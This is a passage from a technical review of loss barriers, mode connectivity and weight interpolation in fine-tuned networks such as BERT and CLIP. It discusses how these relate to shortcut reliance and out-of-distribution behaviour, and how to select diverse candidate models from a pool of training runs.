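The second term creates the barrier. At each step, the method picks a random point on the line between the two models, (1 − *t*)θ + *t*θ_C, and computes the loss there on images with the cue. The term is the distance between that loss and a target of 1. At a loss of 1, the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct labels is about 37%. Without a target, the method could keep increasing the loss without limit.

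The third term trains the model to ignore the cue. For each class, it computes the average activation in the network's next-to-last layer for images with the cue and for clean images, then takes the squared distance between the two averages. The penalty is the mean of these squared distances over all classes. The method doesn't need pairs of the same image with and without the cue.

In one test, 60% of the CIFAR-10 images in the first training stage had a cue. Fine-tuning then used 2,500 clean images. The table shows the average accuracy over three seeds.

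| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random picture, correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still followed the box. Its accuracy dropped to 23.6% when the box was in a random place, and it gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time even when the picture was of something else. After CBFT, the box made almost no difference, and the model gave the box's answer for random pictures close to 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. LP-FT, which trains the classifier first, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, with 21.0% accuracy when the box was in a random place.

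Lubana and colleagues see these results as further support for the conjecture, but the third term already penalizes sensitivity to the cue, so success alone is weak evidence about barriers. They therefore also tried leaving out one term at a time. Without the barrier term, accuracy with a random cue was still 69.3% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 36.4% to 17.5%. Without the third term, accuracy with a random cue was 68.8% on CIFAR-10. On Dominoes, however, leaving out the third term made the model do much worse with the correct cue (40.4%) than without any cue (74.2%). It had learned to go against the cue, which also creates a barrier.

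Even the barrier term has a more direct effect that could explain its success. The random points cover the whole line, and those near the new model's end are more than half as likely as those in the middle. At that end (*t* = 0), the mixture is the new model itself. If the new model uses the cue, its loss on images with the cue is very low, far below the target of 1, so the term penalizes it for using the cue whether or not there is a barrier between the two models. Sampling only points near the middle of the line would reduce this effect and give a cleaner test.

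CBFT also requires someone to know the shortcut and collect data without it, so it can remove a suspected shortcut but does not help a developer discover an unknown one.

### Curved paths around a barrier

A straight line is only one way to get from one model to another. Lubana and colleagues credit two studies from 2018, by Garipov and colleagues and by Draxler and colleagues, with the discovery that simple curves of low loss connect separately trained networks. To find such a curve between models *A* and *B*, one can introduce a third set of weights, *C*, and define

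γ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*A* + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*C* + *t*²*B*.

The curve starts at *A*, bends toward *C* and ends at *B*. Training adjusts only *C* to lower the loss at randomly chosen points on the curve. Lubana and colleagues found such low-loss curves between networks that relied on the cue and networks that didn't, although the straight lines between the same networks had barriers.

A curved path of low loss may connect two models even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them, which is a problem for the idea that such models lie in separate basins. If all good models belong to one connected region of low loss, a barrier shows only that the region is not convex.

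Lubana and colleagues present a theorem that, in a network with enough spare neurons, a continuous path of low loss joins any two models that fit the data, whatever their mechanisms. Critics in online discussions have disputed the proof. It relies on a result that, they say, assumes a network of the minimum size has only one solution apart from reorderings of its neurons, which would exclude different mechanisms from the start. A second result cited in the proof appears to avoid this assumption, but only for networks with a layer of about two neurons per training example. BERT's widest hidden layers have 3,072 neurons, far too few for MNLI's roughly 390,000 training examples, so experiments are needed to determine whether curved paths exist between BERT models.

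Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between MNLI models, and the example they plotted took only about 720 training steps. HANS-LO loss peaked along a path where MNLI loss stayed flat, whereas on straight lines MNLI loss peaked and HANS-LO loss did not. Similarly, for the image classifiers, curves that were flat on one version of the images were not flat on the others.

The HANS-LO peak means some models on the curve do worse on these sentences than the models at either end, even though their MNLI loss is just as low. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the connected region contains many models that rely on shortcuts, and that ordinary training still finds better ones. However, the path-finding procedure used only MNLI loss, so nothing in it steered the curve away from shortcut models. The curve therefore shows that such models exist, but not how likely a normal training run is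 to reach them.

Straight lines are still useful for comparing models, even when curved paths connect them. If a curve can join almost any two good models, then finding one doesn't show whether they behave alike. A straight line is a stricter test that some pairs pass and others fail, and on MNLI the result is associated with HANS-LO accuracy. The curves do undermine the idea of two isolated pits, each with its own algorithm.

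Some participants in the online dispute also question that picture, arguing that a network can build two algorithms at once, so its place on the loss surface shows only which one currently dominates. Their example is a small network that learns addition with wraparound, as on a clock face. It first memorizes its training examples and, much later, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers who examined the internals of such networks found that the components of the general method had been forming since early in training, long before they affected the answers.

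Juneja and colleagues define a basin by the shape of the loss, so whether models in the same basin share an algorithm is an empirical question. Others reply that a basin contains only one algorithm because adding any new component moves the network to a different basin, but this makes the claim true by definition. Under the loss-based definition, the addition example is a reason for caution, because two models in the same basin could behave alike today but contain different half-built components that matter after further training.

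### Reordered neurons and other symmetries

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute exactly the same thing. Suppose that in one network the first hidden neuron detects negation and the second detects word overlap, and that in the other network they have swapped places. Averaging the weights gives two neurons that each do half of both jobs. This is permutation symmetry. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights before and after a hidden layer, φ is the function each neuron applies and *P* is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

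*W*₂φ(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*P*ᵀ)φ(*PW*₁*x*).

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order explains the barriers between ordinary trained networks, so the right reordering would remove them. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues then developed practical ways to search for such a reordering, such as pairing neurons with similar weights or activations, and removed the barrier between some image classifiers. The networks that Lubana and colleagues trained with and without cues seem to be an exception, because a barrier remained between them after this kind of search.

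Juneja and colleagues applied the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to their own BERT models, matching the neurons within each attention head. The best match they found left every neuron where it was. They note that the search might have missed a better reordering.

The BERT barriers predict HANS-LO accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that neuron order explains them. Reordering neurons does not change a model's answers, so if the barriers reflected only an arbitrary order, we would not expect them to predict accuracy.

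Transformers such as BERT have symmetries besides the reordering of neurons. An attention head compares two words by turning one into a query vector and the other into a key vector, then taking their dot product. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that rotating both vectors in the same way leaves the dot product unchanged. The two matrices that determine what information a head passes on can also be rotated together without changing the head's output. Because a rotation can be by any angle, there are infinitely many of these symmetries, compared with a finite number of ways to reorder neurons.

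An attention head computes the same function if its query weights *W*_Q are replaced with *UW*_Q and its key weights *W*_K with (*U*⁻¹)ᵀ*W*_K, where *U* is any invertible matrix. Rotations are a special case. With single numbers in place of matrices, query and key weights of 1 and 1 have a product of 1, as do weights of 2 and 0.5. But the averages of the two pairs, 1.5 and 0.75, have a product of 1.125.

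Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from unusual special cases, the only ways to change an attention layer's weights without changing its function are to reorder the heads and to apply such matrices within each head. This holds for models that add information about word position to the input, as BERT does. Many newer language models use rotary encodings, which put a rotation between query and key and so allow far fewer of these changes.

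BERT has 144 attention heads, each with two places where an invertible 64 × 64 matrix and its inverse can be inserted so that they cancel. Its weights can therefore move in 144 × 2 × 64² ≈ 1.2 million independent directions without affecting its output. The search by Juneja and colleagues covered none of these continuous changes.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show how much the wider symmetries matter. They trained small transformers from different random starting points and searched for changes that preserve each network's function while lowering the loss of the mixtures. One version of the search could only reorder the dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, while the full version could also rotate that vector.

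| Network and data | Barrier without matching | Reordering only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Someone who tried only reorderings would have concluded that the vision transformers occupied separate basins. This result weakens Lubana and colleagues' assumption that other symmetries matter little because training rarely produces networks that differ in those ways. The assumption may hold for rescaling, since weight decay favors balanced weights, but neither weight decay nor a random starting point favors one rotation over another.

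These transformers, however, started from different random weights, while the BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning should also do little to move the BERT models apart along a symmetry. The loss does not change in those directions, so the gradient has no component along them, and very small steps of plain gradient descent would not move the weights that way. BERT's usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the step for each weight separately, so some drift is possible. This drift could account for part of the barrier between the two MNLI groups, but probably not all of it.

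One could check this by applying the wider matching methods to pairs of MNLI models from different groups. If the convexity gap disappeared, the two models would still give different answers on HANS-LO, because matching preserves what each model computes. The pair would be an example of models with different strategies and no barrier between them.

If a barrier remained after matching, the result would be harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues trained transformers after resetting different parts of their weights. When they reset only the first attention layer, matching reliably connected the networks. When they reset the whole network, matching worked only on small datasets, and barriers remained on ImageNet and three large text collections. They do not conclude that those networks are truly disconnected, because nobody has fully described the symmetries of a deep transformer or found a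 general way to prove that a match is the best one. The conjecture by Lubana and colleagues applies only to barriers that no symmetry can remove, and no available method can establish that a barrier between networks like BERT is of that kind.

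## Finding candidates with different behavior in a pool of trained models

If the groups found by interpolation tend to behave differently, a developer choosing among fine-tuned models can test a few from each group instead of testing every model or relying on the standard score. The developer doesn't need to know what a barrier shows about the models' mechanisms to do this.

The standard score can mislead in recent systems too. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six runs of a speech recognition model differed only in their seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the in-domain test, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score did worst on Common Voice.

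### From a pool to a short list

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a pretrained model with different seeds.
2. Discard any copy that fails the standard test.
3. Measure the convexity gap (the largest barrier on any stretch of the line) between every two remaining models, using training or validation data.
4. Group the models by spectral clustering, and check that the table of gaps shows clear blocks.
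5. Take one or more models from each group to the stress tests, such as a diagnostic set or a trial with real users.

Juneja and colleagues measured gaps and grouped models this way, but scored all 100 MNLI models on HANS to see whether the groups behaved differently. Using the groups to choose which models to test therefore extrapolates from their results.

Gaps on the training data are enough for step 3, because on MNLI, training gaps predicted HANS-LO accuracy as well as validation gaps did. A developer can therefore keep the held-out examples for scoring. Kwok and colleagues found slightly larger barriers on training data than on test data, because models fit their training data closely, and a loss that starts near zero has more room to rise.

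The procedure needs no labeled out-of-distribution examples, but it doesn't show which group is better. Choosing the larger group would have been right for HANS-LO but wrong for CoLA, where the isolated model had the best out-of-distribution score. The procedure also doesn't identify each group's strategy. Juneja and colleagues could call their MNLI basins syntax-aware and syntax-unaware only because HANS already existed. Without HANS, they would have known only that the models formed groups of 88 and 12 with slightly different MNLI accuracy.

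One way to look for the difference is to run a model from each group on unlabeled text and read the inputs on which they disagree. Someone still has to work out what the disagreements have in common.

Testing one model per group is rarely enough, because models within a group also vary. Suppose a developer can test only five of the MNLI models on HANS-LO and wants the one that scores highest. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the published average and spread, the best of five models picked at random from the whole pool would score about 42% on average. Picking all five from the larger group raises this only to 43%, because most random picks already come from that group.

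Grouping is more useful for finding out how differently the candidates can behave. Five random picks have about a 52% chance of missing the smaller group, while the grouping procedure guarantees a model from it. The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* gives a related reason to want variety. If a developer filters models by inspecting their internals, the filter may reject all of them unless the pool is varied enough for some to pass.

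### How many runs to train

The procedure can only find a basin that at least one run has reached. If a share *p* of runs ends in some basin, *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the number of runs must satisfy

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

The smaller MNLI basin contained 12 of 100 runs, so *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 24. The isolated CoLA model was one of 48 runs, which gives *n* = 143.

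Both figures depend on uncertain shares. The 95% confidence interval for 12 in 100 is about 6% to 20%, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from 14 to 46. For 1 in 48, the interval is so wide that the number could be anywhere from 26 to several thousand. A developer with a new task has no estimate of *p* and can only decide how rare a basin is worth looking for.

Real pools are often smaller than this. The forum post mentions a project on learning to summarize from human feedback, which chose its reward models (models that predict which answers people prefer) from among 3 to 10 seeds. If a basin holds 12% of trained models, a pool of 3 has a 68% chance of containing none from that basin, and a pool of 10 has a 28% chance.

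A single model from a rare basin is hard to interpret because it might just be an odd run. If 12% of runs end up in a basin, it takes 38 runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least two models from it.

### What it costs to compare every pair

Fine-tuning the 100 QQP models took 500 GPU-hours (5 per model), and comparing all pairs took another 114. Training time grows linearly with the number of models, but the number of pairs grows roughly quadratically. On CoLA, which has a small training set, fine-tuning 48 models took about 10 GPU-hours and comparing them took 28. At those rates, the 143 CoLA runs from the calculation above would need about 30 GPU-hours of training and 250 of comparison.

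Most of the comparison cost comes from running mixtures. With 4,950 pairs, nine mixtures between the ends of each line and 512 examples per mixture, the total is

4,950 × 9 × 512 ≈ 22.8 million evaluations,

where one evaluation means running one model on one example. The 100 original models add only 51,200 more.

Testing every model directly on HANS-LO takes far less compute than the comparison. McCoy and colleagues put 5,000 examples in this part of HANS, so 100 models need 500,000 evaluations, which take about one forty-sixth of the compute. At the speed implied by the 114 GPU-hours, they would take about 2.5 GPU-hours, or 90 seconds per model. Testing the models on all 30,000 HANS examples would take only 3 million evaluations. A developer who has a diagnostic set like HANS should run it on every candidate.

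If comparing pairs lets a developer test four models instead of 100, it saves 96 stress tests. The comparisons take 114 GPU-hours, so they save compute overall when each test takes more than about 1.2 GPU-hours. Tests that need human experts could easily cost more than that much compute, and so could tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Generative models may also need repeated tests, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that randomness in generating answers adds to the randomness from training.

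Testing the mixtures also takes more compute with larger models, but the increase may be smaller than for agent tests. Computing the loss on an example with a known answer takes one pass through the model, while an agent has to generate text at every step of a task. The developer also needs the weights, which rules out models available only through a company's servers.

The developer could use less computation by running the models on unlabeled inputs from outside the training distribution and grouping the models by how often their answers agree. Running all 100 models on 10,000 such inputs takes a million evaluations. This method measures behavior directly instead of inferring it from the loss surface. Juneja and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it isn't known whether it would find the same groups. Interpolation has a clearer advantage when the developer doesn't know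 what kind of unfamiliar input to collect.

### Fewer comparisons

A developer could avoid most of the comparisons by keeping one representative model from each basin and comparing new runs only with those. This is not a published method, and the figures here are calculations. Suppose the developer compares every pair among the first 24 of 100 runs, which takes 276 comparisons, and finds two groups. Each of the remaining 76 runs then needs two comparisons, which adds 152. The total is 428 comparisons instead of 4,950, which would take about 10 GPU-hours instead of 114. A run with a large gap to both representatives might belong to a third basin, and the developer could keep it as a new representative.

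The shortcut still takes about 2 million evaluations, four times as many as testing all 100 models on HANS-LO. It is also less reliable than comparing every pair, because a model's group depends on only two gaps, and one misleading gap can put it in the wrong group. A representative near the boundary between groups would be a particularly bad choice. One could test the shortcut using only the existing gaps between the MNLI models, by choosing representatives from a random 24 models and counting how many of the other 76 it assigns to the right group.

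Measuring the distance between weights takes even less compute because it requires no evaluations, and distance did almost as well as the convexity gap on MNLI. But distance is a poor predictor of barriers in fine-tuned BERT models, though Kwok and colleagues found a clearer link for OLMo-1B on math problems. A developer who groups models by distance may therefore get useful groups, but can't assume that the groups correspond to basins.

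Kwok and colleagues had better results with activations. On both QNLI and MRPC, pairs of BERT models with higher barriers also had more different last-layer activations, as measured by a version of CKA on 1,000 examples. The developer runs each model on those examples once, so a pool of 100 models takes 100,000 evaluations. Comparing pairs is then simple arithmetic. Whether this would recover the split of 88 and 12 on MNLI remains to be tested.

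### Stopping runs early

Training is the largest expense for the QQP models, so stopping some runs early could save more than making the comparison cheaper. There is a precedent for stopping runs by their ordinary score. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks and used the results to simulate a simple rule. A developer starts *t* runs, pauses them after a fraction *f* of training, and finishes only the *p* runs with the best validation scores. (Here *p* is a number of runs, not a share.) The cost, measured in full runs, is

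*tf* + *p*(1 − *f*).

With enough compute for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task MRPC, the best choice was to start 41 runs, pause them at 30%, and finish 11 (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). On average, this approach gave a better final model than finishing 20 runs, and the other three tasks also showed small but fairly consistent gains.

The same rule could keep a few models from each basin instead of those with the best scores. If 24 QQP runs were paused at 30%, finishing two from each of two groups would take the compute of 24 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 10 full runs, or 50 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for finishing all 24. Comparing the paused models would add about 6 GPU-hours.

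This would work only if a model's basin is already clear when training pauses, which the results of Dodge and colleagues don't show. On their three small datasets, some runs failed outright, which is easy to spot early. On the larger sentiment dataset, SST, scores predicted the final ranking well only after two of the three passes through the data. Runs that all succeed and differ only in their basin could be even harder to tell apart.

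The QQP experiment is more encouraging because the models that drifted were those near the boundary. This suggests a cautious rule of stopping surplus runs near the center of a group and letting runs near the boundary continue.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge such a rule, because always guessing the larger MNLI group is right 88% of the time. Suppose an early check correctly identifies 90% of the models in each group. Out of 100 runs, it would assign about 11 of the 12 models in the smaller group correctly, but it would also assign about 9 of the other 88 to that group. Almost half the models selected as examples of the smaller group would then belong to the larger one. A useful study would report errors separately for each group, on runs not used to set the rule.

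A more direct experiment would copy a run at the proposed stopping point and finish the copies with different data orders, following the method of Frankle and colleagues. If the copies nearly always end in the same group, the basin was already determined when they split. By this test, image classifiers settle into a basin fairly early, as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* confirmed. Fine-tuned BERT models need their own test, preferably on MNLI, where the groups differ most in behavior. The test should also include scoring the finished copies on HANS-LO, because a model could stay in its basin and still change how much it relies on word overlap.

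It might be possible to predict a run's basin without comparing it with other runs. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 passes through the data. From the first five passes and the training settings, they explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. Adding measurements of gradients and weights to the loss and accuracy curves improved the predictions, though sometimes only slightly.

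Naik and colleagues had an easier task in one important way, because their runs had very different learning rates and other settings, and many failed. The runs in a candidate pool share the same settings and reach nearly the same accuracy. Naik and colleagues also recommend using such predictions to help people allocate compute, not to end runs automatically. A developer who stops runs based on their predicted basins can save each run's weights and optimizer state, so that the run can resume later if the prediction was wrong.

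## Making new candidates by interpolating weights

A developer who has two fine-tuned models can make more candidates by mixing their weights. Making a mixture takes a little arithmetic for each weight and no training, so most of the compute goes to checking that it works. Measuring a mixture's loss takes about 9 GPU-seconds at the speed of the BERT comparisons, while fine-tuning a QQP model took 5 GPU-hours. But a mixture is useful only if it matches the original models on the standard test and behaves differently from them elsewhere, and it can fail to do either.

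### Mixtures of the BERT models

Juneja and colleagues measured HANS-LO loss along the lines between the five MNLI models that do worst on HANS-LO. Between the endpoints, the loss fell well below that of the trained models. It fell only slightly on the lines between the five best models, although interpolation improved their MNLI loss more than that of the worst models. The researchers conclude that the basin of the worst models contains models that generalize better than the ones training produces there.

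Accuracy supports this conclusion less, because lower HANS-LO loss did not consistently come with higher accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while loss depends on how much probability the right label gets. For example, if a mixture raises the right label's probability from 1% to 30%, the loss drops from −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to 1.2, but the answer is still wrong. If a model is confidently wrong on most of HANS-LO, reducing its confidence can therefore lower its loss substantially without correcting its answers. Juneja and colleagues suspect a difference in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

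One could check this by dividing an original model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers its confidence without changing any answer. If its HANS-LO loss then matched the mixture's, the mixture's improvement would be mostly due to lower confidence. Kiss and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where the mixture's scores a short way along the line were approximately a constant multiple of the original model's. Multiplying the scores by a constant leaves every answer the same, so the small accuracy gains there must come from the remaining differences between the scores.

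Interpolating between models from the two MNLI groups is less promising, because mixtures near the barrier lose accuracy on MNLI itself and may fail that standard test before they are tested on HANS. The curved paths between the groups avoid the barrier, but finding one requires training.

### Mixing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy

Some of the best results come from mixing the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the pretrained model it started from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tried this on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning it on ImageNet photographs makes it better at ImageNet but worse at related images such as sketches and sculptures. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes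 CLIP and then adds (1 − α) times the original weights to α times the fine-tuned ones. The table shows accuracy for the largest CLIP model in the main experiment.

| α (share of the fine-tuned model) | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.7 | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned CLIP) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

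The equal mixture is more accurate than either endpoint model in both columns. A developer could get the weighted average of the two models' accuracies without interpolating, by picking one model at random for each image. The mixtures matched or exceeded this average at every α on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the classifier. The features *g*(*x*) of an image are then the same in both models, and the scores are linear in the classifier's weights *W*:

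((1 − α)*W*₀ + α*W*₁)*g*(*x*) = (1 − α)*W*₀*g*(*x*) + α*W*₁*g*(*x*).

Mixing the weights is therefore the same as averaging the scores, and when the two models disagree, the average tends to match the more confident model's prediction. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP was more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better for each image. When fine-tuning changes every layer, mixing the weights is no longer exactly the same as averaging the scores. The researchers leave open how the loss surface then relates to errors on shifted images.

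Fine-tuned CLIP models showed the same problem as the BERT seeds. Two learning rates produced models whose accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted images. Interpolating between the fine-tuned and original weights recovered much of the accuracy lost to a bad choice of learning rate.

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. Juneja and colleagues used BERT with a randomly initialized classifier, so it could not do the task before fine-tuning. The WiSE-FT experiments also cover only image classification.

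The method doesn't always work, even for CLIP. In *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, Abdollahpoorrostam (2024) interpolated between the weights of the original CLIP and each of nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested the results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Accuracy peaked partway along the line for some of the nine, but for others no mixture did better than the original CLIP, so the best α was 0.

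To find the cause, Abdollahpoorrostam interpolated one layer at a time and kept the original weights in the others. The failing models had at least one layer, called a straggler, that lowered accuracy when interpolated alone. In two failing models, zeroing a random half of the fine-tuned weights in these layers before interpolating prevented the collapse.

The sharpness of single layers predicted which mixtures would do well, but the sharpness of the whole model did not. Layer sharpness is hard to use as an early warning because measuring it requires the loss on out-of-distribution images, and a developer who has those images and their labels can test the mixtures directly.

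### Averaging many runs

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged whole collections of fine-tuned models. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the one with the best held-out score and discard the rest. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data.
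2. Start the soup with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until the list is finished.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The greedy soup included five of the 72 resulting models.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
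|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup did about as well as the ensemble, which has to run every model on every image. The uniform soup was more accurate than the greedy soup on the shifted images but less accurate on ImageNet. Choosing models by their ImageNet accuracy therefore slightly reduced accuracy on the shifted images.

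The gains were smaller for a much larger image model. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions and reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the single model with the best held-out score. On shifted images, the soup reached 85.02%, against 84.38% for that single model.

For two models, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation that relates the soup to the shape of the loss:

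*L*(soup) − *L*(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α) × (*V* − *L*″).

*L*″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between the models. *V* measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the labels to which the soup assigns high probability. *V* is never negative, so it always favors the ensemble, but its effect is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. If the loss curves upward like a bowl, *L*″ is positive and favors the soup. At the top of a barrier, *L*″ is negative, so both terms favor the ensemble. The formula assumes that scores change almost linearly along the line. It matched the measured differences well once the researchers excluded models trained with the highest learning rate, which often had barriers between them.

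Results on text were much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and three of T5, another language model, on four tasks from GLUE, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. No uniform soup beat the best single model, and some did far worse. On the acceptability task CoLA, the smaller BERT's best run had a Matthews correlation of 0.591, while the uniform soup had 0. This doesn't prove that the runs were in separate basins, because learning rates ranged from one millionth to one thousandth and a few badly trained models can ruin an average.

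The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied it in the other 10. With BERT, it won in only 3 of 8. The largest gain was 2.1 percentage points on RTE, or about six of the 277 validation examples. The greedy recipe guarantees that the soup does no worse than the best single model only on the data used to pick the ingredients. The researchers may therefore have picked the ingredients and scored the soup on the same examples, which would overstate even these modest gains.

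Averaging has since become common in language model development. Song and Zheng call merging a mainstream part of the process, and *Souper-Model* (2025) applies soups to large language models. The advantage over one well-trained model can still be small. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026), an average of 32 tiny LoRA adapters reached a median accuracy of 85.49%, compared with 85.00% for a single ordinary adapter with the same maximum rank. The 32 adapters also had to be trained together, using a method that keeps them spread out, so this average required new training instead of reusing existing runs.

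A soup combines many models into one, so it doesn't give a developer varied candidates. The greedy recipe starts from the model with the best ordinary score and tends to reject models separated from it by a loss barrier. On MNLI, it would probably produce an average of syntax-aware models. To keep both strategies in the pool, a developer could make a separate soup for each group found by interpolation. This suggestion is an extrapolation, and loss was higher in the middle of three connected BERT models, which is a reason to test such soups carefully.

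### Why averaging cannot remove a shared shortcut

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) shows which errors weight averaging can fix. Its method, DiWA, fine-tunes one pretrained image model many times from the same starting classifier, deliberately varying the learning rate, weight decay, image augmentation and training length. It then averages the weights of all the resulting models, or of only those that improve the average's accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

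With squared error as the loss, the expected error of an average of *M* models is

bias² + variance/*M* + ((*M* − 1)/*M*) × covariance + a term of order Δ².

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how far a single run's prediction strays from that average, and covariance measures how far two runs stray together. These three terms describe an average of predictions. The last term accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions, and it depends on Δ, the largest distance between any ingredient's weights and the average weights.

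Suppose the variance is 0.09 and the covariance is 0.03. One model then has an error of 0.09 on top of its bias, and averaging 20 models lowers this to 0.09/20 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.033. The bias stays the same however many models are averaged.

Ramé and colleagues connect variance and bias to two kinds of unfamiliar data. If the inputs look new but the old cues still work, runs make different guesses, so variance is high and averaging helps. If a cue that predicted the label in training now predicts the wrong one, all runs tend to make the same mistake, which counts as bias. Weight averaging failed when they tested this second case on handwritten digits whose color hints at the right label in training but suggests the wrong one in the test.

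HANS-LO resembles the colored digits because word overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI but never does in HANS-LO. All 100 BERT models failed on passive sentences, so averaging their predictions would fix almost none of those errors. A few models did much better than the rest on subject-object swaps, but an average over the pool would tend to follow the majority, which is usually wrong, and could lose those models' advantage. Averaging weights only approximates averaging predictions, so a BERT soup might do better or worse than this.

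DiWA averaged the weights of 60 runs and reached a mean accuracy of 68.0% on DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets that tests models on kinds of image missing from training. The previous best method, which averages checkpoints from one run, reached 66.9%. Most of that gain depends on training the classifier before the rest of the network. When the classifier started from random weights, averaging 60 runs gave 67.1%.

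DiWA's gains grew as the ingredients made more of their errors on different images. For art images in one dataset, an average of 20 ordinary runs scored 67.3%, and an average of runs with three different training objectives scored 68.4%. But variety helps only while the models stay connected, so the most dissimilar models often cannot be averaged. With extreme settings or different starting classifiers, the average could be worse than its ingredients.

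Models that can be averaged may also be similar to each other. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained copies of a network on separate parts of a dataset. They found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same basin than when they came from different basins. This fits the earlier finding that ensembles from a single basin do worse than ensembles from several. The similarity is only a tendency, however, and HANS-LO scores still vary widely within the larger MNLI group.

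Hepburn and colleagues also found that some mixtures lost up to 15% in accuracy where the loss barrier was between 0.1 and 1, a range they still describe as small. The largest convexity gaps on MNLI were around 0.16, which is within that range, so a developer should check a mixture's accuracy as well as its loss.

### The region between fine-tuned language models

*Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (Gueta, Venezian and colleagues, 2023) studied models fine-tuned on many datasets. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset formed a tight cluster in weight space, and models fine-tuned for the same kind of task formed a looser one. Models fine-tuned on language tasks in general also shared a region. New models sampled from between the existing ones performed about as well as fine-tuned models or better, even on some tasks that the originals had not trained on.

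The center of such a region can also serve as a new starting point for fine-tuning. Gueta and colleagues report that it was at least as good as the pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average gain of 3.06 points in accuracy. This gives a developer a different starting model, which must still be fine-tuned to produce a finished candidate.

These clusters are consistent with the BERT results. All 100 MNLI models were trained on one dataset, so on this map they would form a single tight cluster containing both the group of 88 and the group of 12. An interpolated model can also score well on an ordinary test and still rely on word overlap.

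Plain mixing seems to require a shared pretrained model. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) tried to mix DistilGPT-2, a small generative model, with a model of the same design pretrained separately on web text. Every mixture failed at basic language modeling, producing text that was more repetitive and less grammatical than that of either original model.

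### A trained path between two optimizers

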